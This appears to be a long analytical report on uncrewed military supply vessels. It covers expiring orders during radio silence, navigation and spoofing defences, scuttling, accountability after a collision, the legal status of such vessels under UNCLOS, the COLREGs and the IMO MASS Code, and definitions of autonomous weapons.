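Navies controlled ships for centuries without being able to speak to them. An admiral gave a captain written orders, the captain sailed, and news came back weeks or months later. Supporters of prior orders would say that a commander likewise keeps control of a supply vessel that sails without communicating.

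The argument is sound but incomplete, because the admiral also relied on the captain to understand the purpose of the written orders. A captain told to bring ammunition to a garrison knows that it is meant to help the garrison, and will not hand it over to just anyone on the quay.

In the earlier case of the captured beach, suppose that contact ends 24 hours before the vessel is due. The vessel will cover the last 288 miles on its old orders. Eight hours after contact ends, the unit withdraws and the enemy captures the beach. The vessel is still 192 miles and 16 hours away. The centre ashore knows what has happened, and there is plenty of time to turn the vessel round, but the centre cannot send it new orders.

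A captain approaching a landing beach would probably notice smoke, unfamiliar vehicles, or that nobody was signalling from the shore, and would stand off. The software checks only that the position is right, the water is deep enough and nothing blocks the way. If all three conditions are met, it lands the vessel despite those warning signs.

Engineers can fix this case by having the vessel wait for a prearranged signal from the unit. Unforeseen cases are harder, such as a truce agreed that morning or hundreds of refugees standing on the beach. *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations* (2025) describes the general weakness: when communications fail, many systems halt, wait for a person, or rigidly follow their programmed instructions. It also suggests that software should flag when it is acting on incomplete or ambiguous information. A vessel out of contact cannot alert anyone,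 but it could stay offshore when it detects such uncertainty.

Captains can also fail to notice that a mission's purpose has lapsed. In June 1865 the Confederate cruiser *Shenandoah* captured more than 20 American whaling ships in and around the Bering Sea, weeks after the main Confederate armies had surrendered. The captain, James Waddell, did not accept that the war was over until August, when a British ship confirmed it. A person aboard can notice that the purpose has lapsed only if there are signs of it nearby. A captain would see the captured beach, which a vessel might miss, but both might miss a ceasefire signed in a distant capital.

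### Putting limits on old orders

A commander can reduce the danger by making the orders expire. If the vessel may continue for only 12 hours without contact, it stops 144 miles short of the captured beach and loiters there. The Society of Maritime Industries' *MASS UK Industry Conduct Principles and Code of Practice Version 8*, a British guide for civilian operators, treats silence beyond a "critical time period" as an emergency. The period should take account of the vessel's last confirmed position, its level of risk and its cargo, and operators should inform the authorities once it has passed. A ninth edition has since appeared, according to the Society of Maritime Industries' *Maritime Autonomous Systems Regulatory Working Group (MASRWG)*. A navy might refuse to inform the authorities if it was trying to hide the vessel. It could instead start counting the period when the vessel misses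 the report due at the end of a planned silence.

Limits on area can be stricter near people. The vessel might be free to cross the ocean on old orders but forbidden to come within 20 miles of the island without new ones. Remote control needs a similar limit. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), a study of road vehicles, limits remote driving to places where the vehicle can respond safely by itself if the link fails. If the ARV-S loses its link 200 metres from the beach while approaching at 3 knots, it will reach the sand in just over two minutes. Under the rule for road vehicles, an operator could not bring it that close unless it could stop or back away unaided.

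The third limit concerns cargo, because an enemy gains much less from captured drinking water than from captured missiles. This also bears on what silence should mean. Under a recall rule, the vessel lands unless someone tells it not to. Under a confirmation rule, it lands only if someone tells it to. Let *q* be the chance that the enemy takes the beach during the silence, and *m* the chance that a message fails to get through. The recall rule delivers cargo to the enemy with probability

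*qm*

and the confirmation rule leaves a friendly unit without its cargo with probability

(1 − *q*)*m*

If *q* is 5% and *m* is 30%, a vessel following the recall rule supplies the enemy on 1.5% of voyages, while one following the confirmation rule fails the unit on 28.5%. Confirmation is the better rule only if supplying the enemy is more than 19 times as bad as failing to deliver. This threshold is (1 − *q*)/*q*, which doesn't depend on *m*, so the quality of the link affects how often each rule goes wrong but not which one is better.

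For water bound for a dry island, few commanders would think the enemy getting it 19 times worse than their own unit going without, so most should choose recall. For advanced missiles, they might well choose confirmation. Messages would probably fail more often when the enemy holds the beach, which would lower the threshold. If they were twice as likely to fail, it would drop from 19 to 9.5.

A recall works only if the vessel can receive it. Headquarters may be able to reach the vessel only at certain times, for example when a relay aircraft is in range, so it can schedule recall windows in advance. With a window every six hours after contact ends, the first chance to warn the vessel comes four hours after the beach falls, when the vessel is 144 miles from the beach. The second comes at 72 miles, and the third when the vessel reaches the beach, which is too late. If each window has an even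 chance of working, both useful windows fail a quarter of the time. The true figure would be higher, since a jammer that blocks one window will probably block the next.

### Navigation without satellites

A vessel that has lost contact may also lose track of its position, because an enemy who jams its link will probably jam GPS as well. Ukraine's drones lost contact and navigation at once in October 2026 because they had been using their Starlink terminals for both.

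The oldest substitute is dead reckoning, in which a navigator starts from the last known position and adds the distance travelled on each course. This method measures the vessel's movement through the water but not the movement of the water. If the software does not account for a current of 1 knot, the vessel will be 10 miles from its calculated position after 10 hours, and 24 miles after a day. A forecast that predicts the current to within 0.2 knots reduces the 10-hour error to at most 2 miles.

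Being 10 miles off course matters more if the island is low. By the sighting formula used earlier for small boats, a camera 1 metre above the water can see a 100-metre hill from about 23 miles away in clear weather, so a vessel 10 miles off course would detect the hill and correct its course. An atoll whose palms reach only 16 metres is visible from about 10 miles, and the vessel could sail past it without detecting land.

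Other methods can correct the error. The vessel can use radar to match a coastline to the chart, an echo sounder to match the depth of the seabed, and a camera to take the bearings of landmarks or stars. But radar and echo sounders give off signals that an enemy might detect. Under strict emissions control, the vessel is left mainly with its cameras, its inertial system and whatever signals it can receive. In the open ocean, where there are no landmarks, the cameras cannot take bearings when cloud hides the stars.

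The Defense Innovation Unit requires the new ALPV to sense its surroundings passively when it is silent or out of contact, and to navigate accurately enough to reach its destination. Before the prototype phase ends, the company must demonstrate navigation with degraded GPS and with no GPS. The Defense Innovation Unit has not published a maximum allowable error, so it is hard to tell whether a boat that passed could find a low atoll after two days of cloud.

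### False positions and false commands

An enemy may also broadcast false signals that make a receiver calculate the wrong position. This can be worse than jamming, because a vessel that detects the loss of its position can slow down or wait, while one that accepts a false position keeps going. The main defence is to compare sources that are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. At 12 knots a vessel moves about 370 metres a minute, so a GPS position that jumps 5 miles in a minute must be false. Small errors are harder to catch because the inertial system's position estimate also drifts. Depth readings can help because the charted seabed provides a fixed reference, and a reading of 40 metres where the chart shows 400 is a strong warning. The ALPV is also to use M-code, an encrypted US military GPS signal that is harder to imitate.

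An enemy could try to hijack a vessel by sending it false commands by radio, and the usual protection is authentication. The operator's equipment calculates a code from each command and a secret key, then sends the code with the command. The vessel checks the code and ignores the command if it does not match. A counter or time stamp in the message lets the vessel reject a genuine order that an enemy has recorded and sent again. The MASS Code likewise recommends that ships and centres confirm that data are intact and come from an authorised source.

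Authentication proves that a command came from someone with the key, but that person may lack the authority to give the order, or may be an enemy who has captured the console. A navy can require two people to approve the most serious commands, such as a change of destination close to enemy territory. Strict checks can also cause problems after a long period without contact, because the vessel may reject a genuine recall if its clock has drifted or its key has expired.

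### Tampering and scuttling

Someone who cannot take over the vessel by radio can still climb aboard, and there is no crew to stop them. The Defense Innovation Unit therefore wants the new ALPV to resist tampering during the voyage and to let its operators sink it remotely. Military Times links the requirement to concerns about hijacking. Locked hatches and sealed electronics can delay intruders, but with enough time and a towing cable they could take the whole vessel.

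The published requirement does not specify who may order the vessel sunk. The operator can act fastest but may misread a blurred camera picture. A senior commander can better weigh the loss of the vessel and the danger to others, but may be asleep or in a meeting. In the earlier example, a fast boat took ten minutes to reach the vessel from the camera's horizon, and a busy operator needed three of those minutes to understand the situation. A commander who wants to keep the decision would have to be reachable within the remaining seven minutes. Otherwise the commander must delegate it before the vessel sails, with conditions such as the type of cargo, the area and a check that nobody is aboard.

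Boarders would probably jam the link first, so an order to sink the vessel may never arrive. The vessel could be built to sink itself when a sensor detects tampering, but the sensor could not distinguish a raiding party from fishermen who think they have found an abandoned boat, or from friendly marines clearing a rope from the propeller. Sinking after a fixed period of silence is no better, because a 30-minute limit would have sunk two dozen working boats during the Starlink outage of August 2025.

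A less drastic automatic response is to erase the secret keys and software and shut down the engines. This protects the most sensitive information without drowning anyone, and if the vessel does it by mistake, it has to be towed home. The enemy would still get the cargo, but that loss is tolerable for most supplies, and a commander worried about a particular load of missiles could send it on a crewed ship instead.

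Even a properly authorised order to sink the vessel can kill people who are below deck and out of the camera's view, whether or not they had any right to board. A loud warning and a delay of several minutes would give them time to leave, but would also give trained intruders time to stop the flooding.

Scuttling can also pollute the sea. An ALPV carrying its minimum load of 18,000 pounds as diesel would sink with almost 10,000 litres of it, in addition to its own fuel. The British code recommends an oil pollution plan for any uncrewed vessel that holds bulk liquids of this kind. Scuttling is least effective close to a contested beach, where capture is most likely. In 5 metres of water, the wreck could block the next supply vessel's approach, and enemy divers could still recover much of the cargo.

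## Who is in command of a ship with no crew

Someone must have the authority to recall, divert or sink a supply vessel, and someone must be accountable if it hits another ship. On a crewed merchant ship, both roles fall mainly to the master. On an uncrewed military vessel, several people share the master's work, often from different places and at different times.

### Master, commander, operator and supplier

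The master of a merchant ship is legally in charge of it. The master answers for safe navigation and for everyone aboard, and may refuse an owner's order that would endanger life. A military commander decides where a vessel goes, what it carries and how much risk it may take. On a crewed naval ship, these decisions usually involve both the commanding officer aboard and a more senior officer elsewhere who assigns the mission.

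A remote operator steers the vessel over a communications link, or watches while software steers. The software supplier has no authority over any voyage, but its engineers decided months earlier how the vessel would classify a radar echo and how much room it would leave around the object.

One person can hold more than one of these roles. Under *MGN 703*, civil guidance from the British Maritime and Coastguard Agency, a "remote operator" can be anyone with suitable experience who helps to operate an uncrewed vessel from elsewhere, including its master. A navy could also split the roles, giving one officer legal command of 24 vessels while a dozen operators take turns steering them.

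Vessels may also sail with a civilian mariner aboard. A contributor to Lawfare, a website on national security law, asks how responsible a remote commanding officer remains if that civilian can override the vessel's preset orders. A reasonable answer would depend on what each could see. The mariner should be responsible for ignoring a danger that was obvious from the deck, and the officer for the orders.

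### A collision in the strait

Suppose the vessel on the example voyage is crossing the busy strait at 12 knots, at night and in heavy rain. A wooden fishing boat lies ahead, hauling in its nets. The vessel's software detects it at 0.8 nautical miles, four minutes before they would collide, and raises an alert. The remote operator is helping another vessel and takes three minutes to open and understand the camera picture. The operator orders a turn with one minute left, but the vessel still strikes the boat, and three people end up in the water.

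An investigation then finds that the supplier knew from trials that its latest update detected wooden boats late in heavy rain. The supplier had put this in a technical note to the office that bought the vessels, but nobody passed the note to the commander, who chose the strait because going around it would have added 108 miles and nine hours. The officer acting as the vessel's master that night had seen the forecast, but kept the speed at 12 knots and gave the operator six vessels to watch.

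| Person | Decided | Knew or could have known | Should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software supplier | To release the update | That it detected wooden boats late in rain | The flaw, and whether the warning was clear enough |
| Commander | To use the strait | The traffic and, by asking, the flaw | The route, and not learning the vessel's limits |
| Acting master | The speed, and six vessels for one operator | The forecast and the operator's workload | Unsafe speed and a poor look-out |
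| Remote operator | Which vessel to help first | Only what was on the screen | That choice, if it was unreasonable at the time |

Although the operator was closest to the accident, they had the least influence on it. They are still the easiest person to blame, because the log records the late turn and its time. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame when a larger system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash. The case also fails the tracing condition for meaningful human control, because nobody both understood the flaw and accepted responsibility for the voyage.

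Compensation is separate from blame and normally comes from the vessel's owner, here the United States. The Public Vessels Act of 1925 lets people sue the government in American courts for damage that its vessels cause. Foreigners can sue only if their own country would allow Americans a similar claim. Courts divide the loss according to fault. If the fishermen lost $500,000 and a court put 20% of the blame on them for showing the wrong lights, they would recover $400,000.

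The supplier might pay nothing, because in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) the US Supreme Court protected makers of military equipment from certain claims over design defects. The protection applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker warned the government of any dangers only the maker knew about. The technical note might satisfy the last condition even though nobody on duty had read it. The first would be harder to satisfy if the software had learned from examples, because nobody would have specified exactly how it should recognise a wooden boat in rain.

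The military can discipline people for a collision even if they were not steering. Seven sailors died when the destroyer USS *Fitzgerald* collided with a container ship off Japan in 2017. The commanding officer was asleep in his cabin, but the Navy still removed him from command. Such strictness gives captains a reason to train their officers well and to leave clear instructions on when to wake them. The same strictness would be fair to an officer ashore only if that officer could choose the operators, limit how many vessels each one watches, and refuse an unsafe voyage.

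### Look-out and good seamanship

The COLREGs apply to all vessels on the high seas and connected waters, including military ones. The US *Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (U.S. Marine Corps, 2022) confirms that government ships must follow them even when immune from foreign jurisdiction.

Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means". On a strict reading, sight and hearing are human senses, so software cannot keep a look-out alone. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute leans toward this reading, arguing that electronic detection is vital but that professional mariners give a look-out its legitimacy. On a looser reading, a look-out only has to meet the rule's purpose, which is a full appraisal of the situation and the risk of collision, so cameras and microphones could be enough if they worked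 as well as an alert sailor.

An operator ashore who watches a live picture might satisfy even the stricter reading, since Rule 5 does not specify where the look-out has to be. But an operator who divides an hour among six vessels can hardly be watching each of them "at all times". A vessel under radio silence has no human look-out, so it can operate lawfully only under the looser reading. Courts have not yet settled which reading applies to uncrewed ships.

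Rule 2, which requires good seamanship, holds responsible "any vessel, or the owner, master or crew". A court could probably treat a remote operator as crew. The rule does not list the supplier, so a claim against the supplier would have to rest on other law, such as contract or product liability. In the example, an ordinary mariner would probably have slowed down in heavy rain among fishing boats. Removing the crew should not lower that standard, because the fishermen face the same danger whether or not the ship has a crew.

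The COLREGs also define a vessel as "not under command" when exceptional circumstances prevent it from manoeuvring as the rules require, whether or not a captain is aboard. Such a vessel shows two red lights at night so that others keep clear. A supply vessel with a failed rudder would qualify, but one that has lost its link and can still steer itself would not. Planned radio silence would not qualify either, because it is not an exceptional circumstance.

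### What the law of the sea requires

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) is the main treaty on rights and duties at sea. Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* explains that the United States has never joined it but treats many of its provisions as customary law, which binds states whether or not they sign.

Article 94 requires the state whose flag a ship flies to ensure that a qualified master and officers are in charge of it. The crew must also be appropriate in number and qualifications for the ship's type, size, machinery and equipment. A government could argue that the appropriate number aboard a highly automated ship is zero, but it is harder to argue that the ship needs no master. The article does not require the master to be aboard, but a person who has never seen the vessel's software limits and cannot reach it is only formally in charge.

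Under Article 96, ships that a state owns or operates and uses only for non-commercial government service have complete immunity on the high seas from the jurisdiction of other states. A foreign coastguard therefore may not arrest or search them. The article does not mention a crew. Article 98, on rescue, assumes that a ship has a master who can help people in danger.

If the collision happened outside any country's territorial sea, Article 97 would allow only the flag state or the accused person's own country to bring criminal proceedings against the master or anyone else "in the service of the ship". That phrase should cover an operator in Hawaii, although the drafters were thinking of people aboard.

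### Can people ashore crew a warship?

Under Article 29, a warship must belong to a state's armed forces and carry external marks of its nationality. A commissioned officer must command it, and its crew must be under regular armed forces discipline. Only ships that meet this definition may exercise belligerent rights at sea, such as attacking enemy ships, capturing merchant vessels and enforcing a blockade.

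The requirements that a warship have a commissioned officer and a disciplined crew grew out of the abolition in 1856 of privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to attack enemy trade. The Lieber Institute's *Vessels of War* explains that the officer guaranteed state authority, and the disciplined crew provided a clear line of state control and responsibility.

The United States takes the broad view. According to the U.S. Marine Corps and its co-publishers, people can command, crew and operate a warship remotely, so neither the commanding officer nor the crew has to be aboard. The Newport Manual, a guide to the law of naval warfare, takes a similar position. Contributors to its first edition wrote in Defense One (2023) that state practice already recognised uncrewed warships with full belligerent rights.

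The best argument for this view is the purpose of Article 29. An operator in a naval headquarters can be under stricter discipline than a sailor on a remote patrol boat, and the article does not contain the words "on board". *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare* presents itself as a restatement of existing law, but it is weaker support than that suggests, because the US Naval War College published it and its position on this question is close to that of one government.

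*From technology to law*, an article on armed sea drones, accepts the American argument that a remote officer can command a ship. It finds nothing in the ordinary meaning of "command" that requires the officer to be in the same place as the ship. But it reads "manned by a crew" as requiring people aboard, and concludes that an uncrewed vessel cannot be a warship.

The article goes too far in calling this requirement explicit, since the treaty doesn't specify where the crew must be. Still, people in 1982 would normally have taken "manned ship" to mean one with people on board. Schmitt and Goddard's *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems* (2017) also doubts that such vessels can be warships, while CIMSEC's *Unmanned Maritime Systems and Warships* regards their status as uncertain and favours international agreements to settle it. SCSPI's *The US is Trying to Unilaterally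 Shape the International Rules*, a commentary on a Chinese think tank's website, attacks the American position on political grounds, as an attempt to make international law alone.

Other states' practice does not settle the matter. *From technology to law* reports that Australia classes remote and autonomous craft as "naval vessels", a broader category than warships. Ukraine usually calls its attack boats drones or weapons, and there is no public evidence that it has registered them as warships. The Newport Manual treats the expendable, explosive-carrying boats used in the war in Ukraine as weapons.

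Radio silence makes the American view harder to apply. *From technology to law* argues that a fully autonomous vessel has no lawful commander, because software cannot hold an officer's commission. The paper overlooks the possibility that an officer commands the vessel through orders given before sailing. But the crew requirement remains a problem, since it is hard to see who is crewing a vessel that nobody can contact. Company staff would not satisfy it either, because they are not under military discipline.

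### Why auxiliary status suits a supply vessel

Most of this argument need not apply to a supply vessel, because it can be classed as an auxiliary. The *Commander's Handbook* defines an auxiliary as a vessel, other than a warship, that the armed forces own or exclusively control. Auxiliaries have the same immunity from foreign arrest and search as warships. No treaty of general application defines the category, and states need not commission an auxiliary, mark it in a particular way or announce its status.

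There is some disagreement about who may command an auxiliary. The 2023 Newport Manual required a civilian master, which would have excluded many military-run supply vessels. The second edition, introduced in the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025), says only that auxiliaries usually have a civilian master. Germany's manual reserves the term "auxiliary" for government ships with civilian crews. The US Army already runs supply ships with soldiers aboard, and these fit the American definition of an auxiliary. An ARV-S operated by soldiers ashore should fit it too.

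| | Warship | Naval auxiliary | Merchant ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Commissioned officer | Civilian or military | Master |
| Crew | Under military discipline; location disputed | No agreed requirement | Qualified seafarers |
| Immune from foreign arrest | Yes | Yes | No |
| May attack or capture enemy ships | Yes | No | No |
| Under the MASS Code | No | No | Yes, for cargo ships within its scope |

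A vessel with auxiliary status may not take part in attacks. That restriction is no obstacle for a boat carrying water and rations, but the status would be a poor fit for a MUSV whose containers might hold missiles on the next voyage. Auxiliary status also does not protect a vessel from attack.

A hired ship's immunity depends on its flag and contract, which matters for the autonomous merchant vessels that US Transportation Command is studying. The United States claims full immunity for American-flagged ships its military hires for a period of time. It ordinarily claims immunity only from arrest and taxation for those hired for a single voyage, and it claims none for foreign-flagged ships. The same autonomous ship carrying the same ammunition might therefore be open to a foreign search under one contract but not another.

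### The MASS Code and its master

The IMO adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* in May 2026. The code covers cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions, including those that still have a crew. It excludes high-speed cargo craft, warships, naval auxiliaries, and other government ships used only for non-commercial service.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) gives the Code's lower limit as 500 gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume. The IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller vessels as far as practicable. An ALPV in Marine Corps service is outside the Code because it is an auxiliary, and it would almost certainly be too small anyway. A hired merchant ship could fall under the Code whenever it carried commercial cargo.

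A human master is responsible for the ship at all times, whatever its mode of operation, and should have the means to intervene when necessary. The master may work from a remote operations centre, but should be aboard if anyone else is. Several masters may take charge during a voyage, but only one at a time, and each needs enough time to understand the situation before taking over. The master must also approve the voyage plan and any change to it.

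Remote operators must be at least as qualified as international rules require seafarers to be. They must know whether their link is working and who has control, and two places must never control the ship at once. A centre can run several ships, but each ship needs its own document setting out the minimum staff. The Code's chapters set no maximum number of ships per operator or master, but adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require a new review.

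If the Code had applied to the collision in the strait, the acting master would have been responsible for the vessel. The supplier would also have needed a way to account for its software, because the Code calls for software that auditors can trace to the organisations that develop, deploy or operate it. The ship's records should be detailed enough to reconstruct its automated decisions, and the operator should keep them for at least 30 days.

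Schuler (2026), in *IMO Adopts First-Ever Global Rules for Autonomous Ships*, lists the master's legal role, remote operators' responsibilities and liability among the questions raised in the IMO's earlier review. The Code answers the first two fairly fully, but it is a safety code and does not settle who pays for an accident. Another difficult case, on the agenda in IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, is a remote operations centre outside the flag state. The flag state must approve such a centre under the Code, but police or a court in the host country could still shut it down.

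The Code is voluntary for now. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) sets out the next steps. In December 2026, a working group is to plan a period in which governments gather experience with the Code. Work on a binding version is due in 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) gives 2032 as the earliest date and reports that the committee may have to revisit the timetable.

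Navies can borrow from civil rules without being bound by them. The UK Ministry of Defence's *DSA03 DMR Guide to Regulation of Maritime Autonomous Systems* refers readers to British civil rules for small uncrewed workboats. These rules require detailed logs, time for handovers and only one master at a time, all of which would suit a military supply fleet well. They also require that the master can always intervene, which would be unsuitable because a commander could no longer order radio silence.

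### Autonomous, but under oversight

In an analysis for the Centre for International Law at the National University of Singapore, Shani Friedman argues that the Code contradicts itself. It defines autonomous functions as those that work without human intervention, but also requires human oversight and control. Friedman therefore doubts that a completely autonomous function could exist in practice under the Code, and cites its minimum staffing requirement as further evidence.

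Friedman was working from a draft, but the adopted text has the same tension. Autonomous equipment determines its own actions "without human intervention", yet remote operators should "always be able and prepared to take over". The definition partly resolves this, because the equipment has to work without intervention only "under specified conditions". It also does not rule out a person who watches and could step in, as someone using an ordinary autopilot does.

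The adopted text also weakens two of Friedman's other points. Remote operators can fill the required posts, so minimum staffing does not imply people aboard. The text defines a remote operator as "a qualified person", which makes it hard to argue that software could fill the role, although software may still perform and supervise some functions.

The contradiction matters in practice when the link fails, because nobody ashore can then be "always able" to take over. Under the Code, a lost link is a fault, and the ship should enter a fallback state when necessary. The Code has no category for a ship that deliberately sails out of contact for a day. Friedman's criticism is therefore strongest for such voyages, which the Code excludes.

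Friedman also raises the problem of innocent passage, which applies to military vessels too. Ships may cross another country's territorial sea if their passage is "innocent", which rules out collecting information that would harm that country's security. An uncrewed ship's cameras and radar constantly record its surroundings and may send the images ashore. A coastal state could easily suspect a military cargo vessel of spying, even if the vessel was only watching for fishing boats.

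### People in the water

Three fishermen are still in the strait. Article 98 requires states to make their ships' masters help anyone in danger of being lost at sea and, after a collision, assist the other ship's crew. However, a master need not put the ship, its crew or its passengers in serious danger, or go to a distant emergency if nobody could reasonably expect it.

Danger to the crew is one of the usual reasons for not attempting a rescue at sea. A master ashore cannot give that reason when nobody is aboard, and may have to send the vessel into weather that would excuse a crewed ship. But the vessel can do much less than a crewed ship when it arrives. It can stop nearby, shine a light, report its position and call other ships. It could also release a self-inflating raft or lower a net. It cannot lift an unconscious person out of the water, and its propellers may be a danger to swimmers.

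Under the MASS Code, a ship should have a rescue plan and equipment that people can use without a crew's help. It should be able to shelter survivors and let them talk to the remote operations centre. Taking survivors aboard seems to conflict with the rule that the master should be aboard if anyone else is, but the provision for talking to the centre suggests that the rule was not meant to prevent a rescue. A container vessel could have a small shelter on deck. A low-profile craft has little room for one, and waves may wash over the hull.

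The vessel must first detect that it has hit something. A heavy hull may barely slow down when it strikes a small wooden boat, and at 12 knots it will be six nautical miles away after half an hour. If the vessel is out of contact, its software has to detect the impact, stop the vessel and call for help without an operator's approval. That requires an impact sensor and a rule that gives rescue priority over the delivery schedule.

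In wartime, a distress call could also reveal the vessel's position to the enemy. Article 98 contains no exception for secrecy, though a commander might argue that breaking radio silence would put the ship in serious danger. As a compromise, the vessel could drop a raft with an emergency beacon set to start transmitting after an hour. By then the vessel could be 12 miles away, but the search for the fishermen would start an hour late. The commander should make that choice before the vessel sails, since the software has no basis for making it.

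If survivors get aboard, the vessel can no longer continue to a contested beach, and nobody should be able to sink it remotely. The centre has to divert it to a safe port or arrange for another ship to collect the survivors, even if the unit on the island is waiting for water.

### Seizures in peacetime

In a case Schmitt and Goddard discuss, the crew of a Chinese naval ship took an American underwater glider from the South China Sea on 15 December 2016, about 50 nautical miles from Subic Bay in the Philippines. The civilian crew of the survey ship USNS *Bowditch* was nearby, recovering the glider and another like it, and radioed to ask for it back. The Pentagon called the glider a sovereign immune vessel. China said its sailors had found an unidentified device and removed it to protect shipping. It returned the glider five days later.

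In 2022 Iran took three American Saildrones, small wind-powered boats that carried cameras and no weapons. On 29 August a Revolutionary Guard ship took one in tow in the Persian Gulf, and released it about four hours later after a US patrol ship and a helicopter arrived. On 1 September the crew of an Iranian frigate lifted the other two out of the Red Sea, and put them back the next day with two American destroyers nearby. US officials said the cameras were missing. Iran, like China, described the craft as a danger to shipping.

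Neither government openly claimed a right to seize American state property, which suggests that they accepted the rule of immunity, or at least saw no advantage in challenging it. They avoided the rule by treating the craft as hazards, which is more plausible when nobody is aboard. Classing the craft as warships would probably have made no difference, because the American claim rested on government ownership and use. In Iran's case, the arrival of American ships seems to have mattered more than any legal argument.

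Immunity is also of little use to a government that does not want to admit a vessel belongs to it. In December 2024, Philippine fishermen found an underwater drone with Chinese markings off the island of Masbate and handed it to the authorities, who examined it.

Getting a supply vessel back after five days may be too late, because a foreign navy could by then have copied its software, inspected its encrypted navigation equipment and learned from the cargo which unit was waiting for it. There may be no friendly ship within a day's sailing. Seizing the vessel is also less risky than boarding a crewed ship, where sailors might resist and someone might die.

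Clear markings, a radio identity signal and a recorded warning to anyone who approached would make it harder to claim that the vessel was abandoned. But they would defeat the purpose of the ALPV, which is to avoid notice. Under Article 110 of UNCLOS, a warship's crew may board a ship on the high seas if they reasonably suspect that it has no nationality. Ships with immunity are exempt, but the boarding party may be unable to tell that an unlit, half-submerged hull is one of them. Drug smugglers use similar craft, and since 2008 American law has made it a crime to operate a stateless semi-submersible on the high seas with intent to avoid detection.

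## Where transport ends and a weapon begins

A supply vessel with auxiliary status may not attack other ships, so its owner needs to know when a change of cargo or software would turn it into a weapon. This distinction also affects how much scrutiny the vessel gets in the United States, because senior Pentagon officials must approve most weapons that choose their own targets.

### Three definitions

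The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means using lethal or nonlethal force against it. The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select one ship or a particular flotilla, but a type of ship is too broad. A missile fired at one identified frigate is therefore semi-autonomous even if it homes in by itself, while a missile sent to find and sink any frigate of a certain class is autonomous.

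The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, however autonomous they are. An ALPV carrying drinking water is therefore outside the directive for the whole voyage, including the hours when nobody can reach the vessel.

This text may soon change. According to *Defining Autonomy*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but as of early December the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update, so the 2023 version is still the one to go by. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter definitions, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

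In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) noted that international bodies had no agreed definition of autonomous weapons. On 4 September the states in the UN talks on these weapons, 128 by the Italian Foreign Ministry's count (2026), agreed on a shared description, but they have yet to turn it into a treaty. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a December 2025 draft from the group of government experts that held the talks, describes a combination of weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* recounts a dispute in 2025 over the word "identify", which the chair's earlier text had left out. Including it could narrow the description, because a weapon would have to perform all three tasks by itself to qualify.

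Delegates revised the draft until the last evening. Austria later complained of fundamental late changes, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In another automatic UN transcript, recorded hours before delegates adopted the draft without a vote, the chair explains that the description covers what a system "is capable of" doing. The group had considered proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function but did not adopt them.

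The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, also bases its definition on selecting and engaging targets without human intervention. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes how the weapon's sensors compare its surroundings with a general "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The person who activated the weapon therefore does not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The ICRC counts mines as simple autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon's directive excludes them, so an uncrewed vessel that laid sea mines would be placing autonomous weapons only under the ICRC's definition.

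All three definitions depend on the choice of a target and the use of force against it. Software that plans a route or turns away from a freighter does neither. The ICRC says explicitly that autonomy in navigation does not by itself make a weapon system autonomous. At the UN talks, Türkiye recorded its understanding that the agreed text permits autonomous navigation within limits a person has authorised. That is one government's reading, but the other definitions do not conflict with it.

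### How the Pentagon reviews a weapon

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the armed forces put it into service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

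Reviewers have to verify that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended and, if it cannot, will stop or request an operator's input. They also consider the danger to people and objects that are not targets, protection against tampering, and a legal review. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, missions or targets requires a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the process in cases of urgent military need.

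Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review. Some defensive weapons are also exempt, including those that protect uncrewed vessels, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at "materiel" (equipment). The Pentagon still has to test exempt weapons and review their legality.

### Three tests

People can judge a vessel by what engineers built it to do, what it carries now, or what its software chooses without a person. The last two tests matter most because an autonomous weapon system needs both a weapon and software that chooses what to attack. The design test is a poor guide because a navy can put a launcher on a cargo ship, and the UN chair's explanation excludes that test. Intention matters more in the American directive, where exemptions depend on how the armed forces plan to use a weapon.

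| Case | Design | Payload | What the software decides | Autonomous weapon system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Transport | Food | Route and manoeuvres | No |
| Missiles as cargo | Transport | Crated missiles | Route and manoeuvres | No |
| Container that launches missiles on a person's order | Several roles | Missiles ready to fire | Route and manoeuvres | No, if the person chose the target |
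| Same container with automatic targeting | Several roles | Missiles ready to fire | Route, and what to attack | Yes |
| Vessel that relays targeting data | Transport | Cargo, sensors and radios | Route, and perhaps what to report | Not by itself |
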